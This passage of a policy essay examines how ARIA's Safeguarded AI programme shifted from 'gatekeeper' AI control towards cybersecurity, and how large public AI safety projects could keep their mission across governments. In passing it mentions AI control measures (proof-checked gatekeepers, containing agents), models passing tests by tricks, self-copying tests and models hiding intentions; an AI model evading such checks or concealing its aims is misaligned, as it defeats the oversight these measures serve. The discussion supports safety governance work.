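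None of this mentions AI or safety, so ARIA could legally end its AI safety work at any time, and no minister or MP would have to agree.

The Act left ministers with considerable power over the agency itself.

| Subject | What the responsible minister can do | Limits in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Decide how much to give ARIA and on what conditions | No minimum grant |
| Chair and most other non-executive members | Appoint them, and remove them on any grounds the minister considers appropriate | The government's chief scientific adviser always has a seat |
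| Chief executive and other executives | Block the chair's choice, or remove someone already in post | Only for national security |
| Research | Give orders that ARIA must obey | Only for national security |
| Information | Demand it from ARIA | Data protection and legal privilege |
| ARIA's existence | Dissolve it by regulations | Not before February 2032, and only after consultation and votes in both Houses |

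The ten-year bar on dissolving ARIA gives it limited protection. Ministers can't normally abolish a statutory body without a new act, or at least an order under an existing one. The 2022 Act lets them dissolve ARIA by regulations, but only after ten years. After February 2032, ARIA will be easier to close than if Parliament had left the clause out. Parliament can also repeal the Act at any time.

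Cutting ARIA's funding would be a quicker way to stop its work. According to the explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022*, the government had planned in 2020 to invest £800 million in the new agency, but Parliament did not write that sum into the Act. A chancellor could leave the agency in existence and give it almost nothing, much as Congress did to its Office of Technology Assessment.

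Ministers can also influence ARIA more slowly, through appointments. A minister can dismiss the chair without proving fault, and the next chair appoints executives as terms end. The law limits each chief executive to two terms of up to five years, so the post will come up regularly.

The national security exceptions matter more for AI than for most subjects, because a minister could present almost any order about advanced AI as a security matter but would struggle to do so for crop research. The Act does not require ministers to publish orders made on security grounds.

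Parliament also chose not to add ARIA to the bodies covered by the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a public body for its documents. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small staff. The exemption keeps documents from the public, but it doesn't protect ARIA from ministers, who can demand nearly any information. If a minister privately pressed ARIA to drop a project, outsiders would have one fewer way to find out.

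ARIA still has to publish an annual report, and the state auditor examines its accounts. Its files also count as public records.

### What Safeguarded AI set out to do

In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described the plan, which was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits.

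For an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid, then define what counts as safe, for instance that the AI must not raise the chance of a blackout above an agreed figure. The AI would have to supply a proof that its actions met this condition, and a small program would check the proof before the AI could act on the grid. Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found it.

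They would still have to trust the model and the definition of safety. If the engineers had forgotten about ice on power lines, even a valid proof would be no help in a winter storm. The programme's later plan includes tools to help people find such mistakes.

The programme originally had three strands. One would build the mathematical tools. Another would give £18 million, about 30 percent of the budget, to a non-profit that would train AI to use them. The last would try the method in real industries. In April 2025 nine teams, two led from Oxford, were working on the last strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

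There was also a political aim. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

### Why the plan changed

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He thought companies would probably soon build the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for, so it was more likely than not that no applicant would deserve the money. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call. Applications were about to close, and ARIA had planned to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write them.

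Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the next round of industrial projects, such as those on energy grids, and turned the applications strand towards cybersecurity. Teams already at work could finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* again cites the speed of AI progress as the reason, and adds that events had disproved an assumption that companies might keep high-risk AI from the public. If anyone can use a dangerous model through an ordinary chat service, offering a safer way to use it reduces the risk much less.

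That spring, after almost three years in charge, Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, replaced him. ARIA presented the handover as a normal result of fixed terms. Its published team list included Ammann as director in mid-October but no director in late November, which may only be an omission.

Ammann published a new plan for *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools, with work due to end in late 2027. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. By autumn the programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from protecting code on millions of Android phones to containing AI agents. The project teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate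 team attacks what they build.

The first of these changes had a scientific cause. The companies were filling the gap that ARIA had expected to fill. Later evidence supports the forecast. Ammann cites a model that rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself, which would have taken an engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

Politics at least partly caused the retreat from gatekeepers. Ammann doesn't say which governments had become less willing to agree, but ministers in several countries had spent the previous year promising less regulation and faster adoption. They changed ARIA's programme without ordering it to change. Even an agency that can protect its researchers from ministers can't protect a plan that needs other governments to cooperate.

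The turn to cybersecurity is harder to classify. It matches what British ministers wanted from the UK institute, but there is no public evidence that they influenced it. Dalrymple gave technical reasons, arguing that software projects produce results faster than power grid projects and that more people would soon be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. There was also a successful precedent in DARPA's funding of formally verified software, which has a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. That software had withstood attacks by expert hackers on a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who ran the DARPA programme, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Her expertise may have made the choice easier, though Dalrymple was already proposing a verified firewall before she arrived.

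ARIA says its core mission, a mathematical toolkit for assuring AI, is the same. The tools are the same, but their purpose has moved from limiting what AI systems do towards making software harder to attack, which is mostly a move from safety to security. The project on containing AI agents is closer to the original aim. If the programme ends in 2027 without returning to gatekeepers, it will have drifted, and its own staff will have made most of the decisions behind the drift.

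### DARPA survived while its mission moved

DARPA's history is long enough to show how often this can happen. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Four months later, US defence secretary Neil McElroy issued a departmental order creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), mainly to run American space projects. Within about two years, NASA and the armed forces had taken over most of this work. ARPA took on new problems, including missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests and, from 1962, computing.

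DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) traces the internet to work that began in the 1960s under Joseph Licklider, a programme manager. He wanted people to work with computers directly, at a time when most users handed over a stack of punched cards and waited. He gave universities large, loosely defined grants. The network that followed began with four computers, and its first signal travelled from Los Angeles to the Stanford Research Institute on 29 October 1969. Its original goals included secure communication and sharing information between research sites.

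Three weeks later the Mansfield amendment became law. Mike Mansfield, the Senate Democratic leader, thought the armed forces had too much influence over American science, including at universities, and wanted civilian agencies to pay for more of it. His amendment stopped the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress softened this the next year to require only a potential relationship, but managers had learned to justify their projects by military use, and ARPA's own research became more military as a result.

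The agency became DARPA in 1972, when the Pentagon added "Defense" to its name. The Clinton administration removed the word in 1993 because it wanted the agency to help civilian industry as well. Congress, by then under Republican control, put it back in 1996.

These name changes reflect what politicians wanted, but they are a poor guide to what happened in computing, because DARPA's approach also changed while its name stayed the same. George Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, made researchers explain what they were trying to do, who would care and how they would know if they had succeeded. He pressed AI laboratories for results that the armed forces could use. In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year, roughly $1 billion programme whose planned products included a self-driving vehicle and a computerised assistant for fighter pilots. Under Tony Tether, director from 2001 to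 2009, managers set short deadlines and stopped projects that missed them. DARPA's spending on university computer science fell from $214 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2004, while its total spending on computer science rose slightly.

Asking for military relevance was consistent with DARPA's mission, which had always included it. Heilmeier's questions were good, and researchers who disliked them sometimes had no answers. But the kind of research Licklider had funded, with no product expected for ten years, became much harder to fund, even though the agency still looked the same from outside.

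Politicians mostly got their way by choosing the director. In 1990 the Pentagon removed Craig Fields, who had used DARPA money to invest in a small semiconductor company. President George H. W. Bush's officials opposed this kind of support for industry. They did not have to change any law or cancel the other programmes, and Fields's successors knew what had happened to him. Wood and Waterman found that politicians also controlled regulatory agencies mostly by choosing who led them.

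DARPA itself was in little danger. Its programmes had produced stealth aircraft and much of the technology behind satellite navigation, and the armed forces were a customer with a large budget. The agency has lasted 68 years, although it began with an order from a department head, one of the weaker legal foundations in Howell and Lewis's data.

### ARPA-E and the presidents' budgets

Congress created the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, or ARPA-E, in 2007 and first gave it substantial money in 2009. It funds early work on technologies such as batteries and new kinds of reactor. Unlike DARPA, it has no ready military buyer for the results. In his first term, President Trump proposed closing it in four budgets in a row, arguing that private companies should pay for such work.

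| Budget year | President's proposal | Amount Congress approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Close the agency | $353 million |
| 2019 | Close the agency | $366 million |
| 2020 | Close the agency | $425 million |
| 2021 | Close the agency | $427 million |

ARPA-E's budget was $306 million in 2017 and grew by about 40 percent while President Trump was trying to close the agency. Much of the credit belongs to Republicans such as Lamar Alexander, a firm supporter who chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote the energy budget. In 2025 Trump proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half instead of closing it. Congress again approved more than he had asked for, though less than the year before.

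In 2017 the energy department briefly tried to bypass Congress by withholding $91 million of ARPA-E's money, because it expected Congress to accept the president's plan. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this broke the law, and the department released the money. An agency without its own budget line would have had more trouble proving that money had been withheld.

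ARPA-E shows that a legislature can protect an agency against a determined president, but only if the legislature is separate from the executive. ARIA lacks this protection because a British government with a majority in the Commons controls both the proposal and the vote. Congress also protected ARPA-E's budget more than its choice of research. The president nominates the agency's director, so a president who couldn't close ARPA-E could still nominate someone with different ideas about energy.

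### When the model suits a field

An agency's survival is of little use if its model doesn't suit the research. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) argue that the ARPA model suits a field when the research has a practical mission and the technology is at an early point on its S-curve (new technologies usually improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they reach their limits). The existing system should also be failing to develop good ideas, perhaps because they are too applied for universities and too risky for companies.

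Safeguarded AI's mathematical tools fit this standard well. They have a clear purpose, the theory is young, and companies have had little reason to build free tools that others could use to check their products. The cancelled strand no longer fit once AI companies were likely to develop the same abilities anyway, so by this standard Dalrymple was right to stop it. An ordinary funder might have spent the £18 million because it had promised to.

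Much of an AI safety institute's work fits badly with the way DARPA works. Its testers need to run comparable tests on every new AI model for years, keep companies' trust and notice small changes. That work suffers if each leader stays only three years and wants to make a mark. A government that turned its institute into a small DARPA might get some excellent new testing methods but a record of how dangerous models had become with many gaps in it.

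### Less political control, less scrutiny

The main objection to insulating an agency is that it keeps out useful criticism along with interference. ARIA had a test of this in 2026, when its chair, Matt Clifford, who had previously advised the prime minister on AI, took a job at Anthropic. Officials learned of his plans on 31 July and agreed in August that he could stay as chair if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit the company, according to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026). The public found out on 2 September.

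Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked what assessment officials had made before letting Clifford keep both posts (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She called the new job a lobbying role and the conflict of interest "clear". Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he resigned on 6 September and that Onwurah said questions remained. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the search for a successor began. Until then, ARIA could not form partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

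The conflict was real. ARIA's chair appoints the agency's executives, and Dalrymple had said that leading AI companies could use Safeguarded AI's tools to train their next models. A program that checks proofs is useful for training because a model can't pass by finding a trick that works only on the test cases. That may produce more reliable AI, but it also makes the research valuable to Anthropic. Officials had thought they could manage the problem in private, but the arrangement ended four days after MPs and journalists learned of it.

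The following week, peers questioned Fisher about ARIA's partnerships with American firms. She replied that their benefits outweighed the risks and that keeping science companies in Britain was not ARIA's job alone, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). The Act supports her, since it allows ARIA to spend money abroad. But it also requires ARIA to consider Britain's economic growth, so the peers' question was fair. Even so, this kind of pressure could gradually turn a research agency into an arm of industrial policy.

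ARIA's place in government has also moved that way. When Andy Burnham broke up the science department in July 2026, peers pressed ministers to explain what would happen to AI and science funding (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Responsibility for ARIA went to a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. ARIA's legal powers did not change, but the minister who decides its grant now works in a department that has to promote business.

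Scrutiny can also stop an agency from doing harm. In 2002 DARPA began a programme called Total Information Awareness, which would have searched huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. Its manager had the usual freedom to pursue a bold idea. Newspapers reported on the programme, the public objected, and Congress cut off its funding in 2003. Stronger insulation from politicians would have protected this programme too.

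A programme director can also cause drift without politicians being involved. Four people at ARIA ended a strand worth £18 million over a couple of conversations, with no reviewers and no vote. They had good reasons and published them, so anyone can compare the 2024 plan with the 2026 one. White House officials have never explained the US center's halt in publishing as fully. But ARIA chose to be open, and the law would have let it say much less. If a future director lost interest in AI safety and wanted to spend the remaining money on faster chips, they would need to persuade a few colleagues, and the Act would protect the decision from a minister who disagreed.

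## Could a very large public AI safety project keep its purpose

ARIA's AI safety programme has a budget of £59 million, and the US center receives $10 million a year. Some researchers think governments should spend hundreds of times more. A safety megaproject is a proposed, very large government programme to make advanced AI safe, with its own computers and perhaps its own models. Nobody has built one. Its founders would have to keep it working on safety through several elections while it owned computers that many other people would like to use.

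### What people have proposed

The best-known plan is Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He wanted the US government to make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose their plans in confidence and do safety research together. The Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as NIST, would oversee the work. The riskiest training would take place in government data centres cut off from outside networks. Academics could study the inner workings of large models, and government agencies could train their own.

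Hammond also wanted the project to build models far more powerful than companies could yet justify commercially, including some potentially dangerous ones. This would show people years in advance what was coming. He compared the cost of training GPT-4, at most about $200 million, with the Manhattan Project's $24 billion in today's money. He wrote much less about protecting the mission. Safety research organisations would help set priorities or even run the project, which would work at arm's length from industry, but a later president could still give the machines to someone else.

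Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" the same month. The project would bring together leading researchers to work out how to build safe AI before anyone created artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

Other proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, as their model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of "CERN for AI". One would train the most advanced models, a second would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy, and a third would study how to understand and control AI systems.

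*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a very large AI safety project with large computers, many engineers, and access to companies' models by agreement. It warns that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them, and that its staff might copy the models they studied. To reduce these risks, it suggests joint appointments, restricted membership and limits on who sees what. These measures would do more to protect companies' secrets than to preserve the project's purpose.

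Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has proposed a civilian project that would eventually overtake every other AI developer. Its main protection, described in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, is the order of work. Members would first build secure chips and data centres, then solve safety, and only then scale AI well beyond human abilities. Brundage also wants strong protection for whistleblowers and clear rules about who can change a model's goals. But the people in charge would have to keep to this order even once they had the computers to skip ahead.

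*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed blueprint. It proposes spending €30–35 billion over three years on an institution for trustworthy AI. Politicians from the member countries would sit on the main board, set strategy and appoint the director, but stay out of daily decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians openly because they thought a board that looked neutral would invite covert influence. A separate Mission Alignment Board of independent experts would audit the institution and publish some of its findings, without interference from managers.

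One weakness is that the audits are also meant to help the institution respond to "market realities, and policy priorities". The board that guards the mission would therefore also help adapt it to what governments want.

Treaty-based plans go further. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory and forbid anything riskier until people knew how to make it safe. This monopoly would free the laboratory from pressure to keep up with competitors, but would also make control of the laboratory far more valuable.

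These ideas have some support in the industry. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He had long hoped that developers would work together scientifically as AGI came closer.

### Why the purpose might not last

The pessimistic argument has four steps:

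1. The project would outlast several governments.
2. Its computers, staff and methods would also help to make AI more capable.
3. Those other uses would be worth more to the people paying for it.
4. Funders bend a project towards the uses they value most, so its purpose would change.

How many governments the project would have to last through depends on its task. Hammond had a sprint in mind, which might face only one election. The Manhattan Project, for example, tested a bomb within three years of its founding. But testing AI models has no natural end, because companies keep releasing new ones, and Petropoulos and colleagues hope their institution will bring benefits for decades. Even three years may be too long to avoid a change of leadership. Britain had three prime ministers between the UK institute's founding in November 2023 and July 2026.

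The computers needed for AI safety research are almost equally useful for making AI more capable. In the European blueprint, about €25 billion of the initial money would go to data centres, which could also train commercial chatbots. The institution would rent out spare capacity and license some of its models, so from the start it would have customers paying for uses other than safety research.

Safety research methods vary in how much they also make models more useful. Testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer does little to make it more useful, but training a model to follow instructions makes it easier both to control and to sell. A project could choose work with little of this overlap. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* points out that researchers can design many tests using only the ordinary access that customers get. Studying a model's internal workings requires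 more access, but not necessarily to the newest model.

A project limited to this work would need fewer computers, so a government would have less to take. It would also struggle to work out how to control systems more powerful than any now on sale, which is the question that best justifies a megaproject. The overlap is therefore a serious problem mainly for a project that trains its own frontier models.

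There is plenty of evidence that funders value capability more than safety. Berg and Ho's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress in 2024 was a Manhattan Project-like programme for "racing to" AGI. Meanwhile, the US center's budget has not grown.

But the risk depends mainly on how much a government would gain by redirecting the project. Companies already spend heavily on AI capability, and Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. An American president who took over a safety laboratory with a budget of $10 billion a year would add modestly to the country's AI capability and might lose its only large public safety programme. A much bigger project would be more tempting to redirect, since Berg and Ho estimate that a full national effort could bring forward the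 growth in computing power for AI training by two years.

The temptation would also be greater in Europe than in the US. European countries have few leading AI developers, so a public laboratory with €25 billion of data centres might be their best chance of catching up.

The last step of the argument assumes too readily that funders can do what they want. A government needs the legal power to redirect a project, and often the consent of others. It may also find it easier to buy AI from a company than to fight for control of a laboratory. The argument shows that the pressure would be constant, but not that it would always succeed.

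However, a government could redirect the project gradually. If managers moved 5 percent of the remaining safety work to other uses each year, always for a good reason, about 60 percent of the original work would be left after ten years.

The purpose could also change before the project opened. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the politically realistic version is a new laboratory trying to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little for safety. It favours a treaty that sets limits on AI, followed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Better rules would not easily answer this objection, because rules can only protect a purpose that the founders have agreed on. If a government funds the project only because it wants a European rival to OpenAI, building that rival would not be mission drift.

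### How the risk adds up

A small risk at each election can become a large one over a project's lifetime. As an illustration, if each new government has a chance *r* of rewriting the mission, the chance that the mission survives *n* changes of government is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Changes of government | Missions intact if the risk is 25% each time | Missions intact if the risk is 10% each time |
|---|---|---|
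| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 56% | 81% |
| 4 | 32% | 66% |
| 8 | 10% | 43% |

If projects face a 25 percent risk of losing their mission at each of four changes, about a third would keep it through all four. Cutting the risk to 10 percent would roughly double that share. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping its mission through all four, a project would need a risk of about 2.6 percent each time.

How soon a project faces four changes of governing party depends on the country. The US presidency changed party four times between January 2009 and January 2025. In Britain, the last four changes happened between 1979 and 2024, although prime ministers changed much more often.

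There is little evidence for choosing between the two columns. Ministers rewrote the remits of the UK institute and the US center within eight months of the first change of governing party. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they give little support for a risk as low as 10 percent. But a rewritten remit doesn't necessarily mean a lost purpose, since the UK institute kept most of its work.

The formula also assumes that a lost mission is never restored. If each later change of government had a 25 percent chance of restoring it, 53 percent of projects, instead of 32 percent, would have their original mission after four changes, though some of them would have spent years on other work.

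The formula also assumes that every project faces the same risk. Suppose half the projects are well protected, with a 5 percent risk at each change, and half are badly protected, with a 45 percent risk. The average risk is still 25 percent, but 45 percent of the projects survive all four changes, and nearly all of those are well protected. Good design at the start would therefore matter a great deal.

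### Lessons from four large projects

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around then, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and in August the US dropped two bombs on Japan.

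The task was always to build a bomb, the US was still at war, and officials had discussed Japanese targets as early as 1943, so calling this mission drift would be too simple. But many scientists' reason for joining the project disappeared, and nobody had to decide again whether to continue. Founders who justify a safety megaproject by a particular danger should also say what happens to its computers and staff if that danger passes.

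Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. But the lesson here doesn't depend on AI being like a bomb, since any large organisation with money and a deadline can build up the same momentum.

During the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, the US National Institutes of Health set aside a share of its genome budget for research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. The share began at 3 percent and later rose to 5 percent, a level Congress wrote into law in 1993. A fixed share grows with the programme, so managers can't expand the main work without also increasing funding for the smaller activity. However, the ethics researchers could not stop or change the laboratory work, and critics complained that they depended on the programme they were supposed to examine.

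CERN's founders protected its purpose mainly through prohibitions. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government. Changing the definition of a research programme requires the support of two thirds of the member states, and amending the convention requires the support of all of them.

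The ban on military work has lasted more than seventy years. A copy of the original treaty in the British foreign ministry's archive, FCDO (1960), has the same wording as the current one. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, has a similar rule, and some German institutions have committed to doing only civilian work.

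Keeping its purpose has been easier for CERN than it would be for an AI laboratory. Particle collisions have little military use, so CERN's members give up almost nothing by keeping its ban on military work. The ban also doesn't cover what others do with CERN's published results. An AI laboratory that published everything under a similar ban could leave armed forces and criminals free to use its methods. CERN's treaty has not kept politics out altogether either. Russia, an observer since 1991, lost that status in 2022.

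The US Genesis Mission shows what a government may fund when safety is not the aim. President Trump's founding order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the project's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's and describes a race for global dominance in AI. The Department of Energy is building a shared platform of computers, scientific data and AI agents to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The Department of Energy (2025) said the programme would double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

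Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 AI research projects by July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). That is about 500 times the US center's yearly budget, though the money may cover more than one year. If Congress gave safety research 5 percent of this money, the same share as in the genome project, the $250 million would be enough to run the center for 25 years.

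The order requires strict cybersecurity and careful vetting of users, but does not require anyone to study whether the AI systems themselves are safe. The energy secretary must update the list of research problems every year to match the administration's priorities, and may put a political appointee in charge of daily operations. Genesis can therefore change its priorities with each new president without drifting from its purpose. NIST, the US center's parent, joined Genesis in August through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

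Genesis also shows how a popular programme can draw money from less popular ones. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. The administration had also proposed letting political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which research to fund. Hammond had suggested housing his safety project in the Department of Energy, which now has a programme with a different purpose that the president compares to the Manhattan Project.

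### Seven safeguards

Founders could combine several protections, each against a different pressure, but a determined government could get around any of them.

| Safeguard | Pressure it blocks | What it costs | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause in law | A minister's rewriting the remit by announcement | Lawmakers must act when the science changes | Read "safety" to include national strength |
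| Multi-year money | Threats to the budget every year | Failing work may keep its funding | Move money between teams without changing the total |
| Several funding countries | One government's change of mind | Slow decisions, and members who want contracts at home | The largest payer threatens to leave |
| Separate promotion agency | Managers' trading safety for growth | Two sets of staff and computers | "Temporary" loans of staff and machines |
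| Duty to publish | Unannounced changes in the work | Outsiders may learn dangerous methods | Delay or classify the results |
| Outside audit | A slow shift in how staff use their time and computers | Auditors need rare skills and access to secrets | Choose friendly auditors or ask narrow questions |
| Closing date | New work found to keep a project alive | Good staff leave early and useful research stops | Renew the project on the government's terms |

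A purpose clause works better if it forbids something specific, as CERN's does. Ministers can argue that almost any AI research promotes safety, but they would find it harder to evade a rule that at least 80 percent of computing time must go to safety research, or that the laboratory may not train models for sale. A ban on all military work might go too far for AI, because somebody should test the models that armed forces use. A law could instead let the laboratory test military systems but not build them.

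Multi-year funding needs to outlast the equipment it buys. Petropoulos and colleagues note that AI chips last about four years on average, roughly one presidential term. If the founders paid for only one set of chips, each new government could set conditions when the chips needed replacing. Petropoulos and colleagues also note that CERN's members commit for at least seven years.

Adding countries could help more than anything else on the list. In the earlier illustration, each change of government brought a 25 percent risk of a new mission. Suppose instead that three governments must all agree to any change, and each independently has a 25 percent chance of wanting it in each round. The risk falls to about 1.6 percent, and 94 percent of missions survive four rounds. But governments often respond to the same events, and if all three always changed their minds together, the risk would return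 to 25 percent and only 32 percent of missions would survive four rounds.

In the European blueprint, countries that pay more could have more votes, which would give the largest funders more influence over the mission. To limit that influence, major strategic decisions could require large majorities of both the full membership and the founding members.

Protection by international treaty is slow to set up. CERN's convention took effect more than two and a half years after the first agreement on the laboratory. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore prefer a form of EU partnership called a Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, was running ten months after it was proposed. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, takes the opposite view and credits CERN's binding treaty for its growth. Founders could start with a Joint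 Undertaking and negotiate a treaty while the project was still popular, but they would have to finish before the governments that wanted it lost office.

Governments have separated safety from promotion in aviation and nuclear power, but the cost of computers makes this harder in AI. No government is likely to buy two sets of data centres at €25 billion each. If a safety laboratory and an industrial programme shared one set, whoever scheduled the jobs would decide whose work came first. The law would have to reserve computing time for safety research, much as Congress reserved money for genome ethics.

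Publication and audits work best together. A laboratory may have good reasons to withhold a method for making a model hide its intentions, but it could still publish how many computing hours went to safety, to defence and to paying customers. Auditors with access to secret work could check the figures. The checked figures would also reveal a gradual shift in the laboratory's work, even if its name, governing law and budget stayed the same.

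A closing date is meant to prevent mission drift, but it can also cause it. As the date approaches, managers need a reason for the project to continue, and the most persuasive one is that it serves whatever the current government wants. Each renewal then poses a risk similar to that of a change of government, listed in the table of risks. Founders could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who would receive the computers if the project closed, and by having outside scientists judge whether the original problem still existed.

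### Would a security purpose keep the project funded?

The argument that a security label protected the UK institute could also apply to a megaproject, since politicians reliably pay for defence. Petropoulos and colleagues argue more broadly that their institution must strengthen the EU's economy and security, as well as the science of trustworthy AI, to justify its existence in the long run.

American history partly supports this view. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4 percent of the country's economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today, according to Lawfare. Both began as contests with an enemy. The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, had no comparable purpose, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Rising costs and a lack of foreign partners also contributed to the cancellation.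 CERN is a counterexample because it has kept its funding for decades while refusing military work, though it costs far less than Apollo did.

An AI safety project would need help from the security services in any case. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites research by RAND, an American think tank, which found that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models without government help. Brundage also wants governments closely involved for this reason, and suggests that the NSA could regularly attack the project's defences to find weaknesses. But he warns that such help could turn into capture by the "national security state", and that the appearance of capture would also be harmful, because other countries might conclude they were in a race.

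A project with a security purpose could still work on accidents and loss of control. Its founding law could justify the budget on security grounds and also list that work among the project's duties.

Funding justified by competition with another country also depends on that competition continuing. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first moon landing, and the agency later cancelled the last planned Apollo missions. If politicians promoted a safety megaproject as a way to beat China, an agreement with China to slow AI development and share safety research would weaken the case for funding the project, even though the slowdown would give researchers more time to use the money well.
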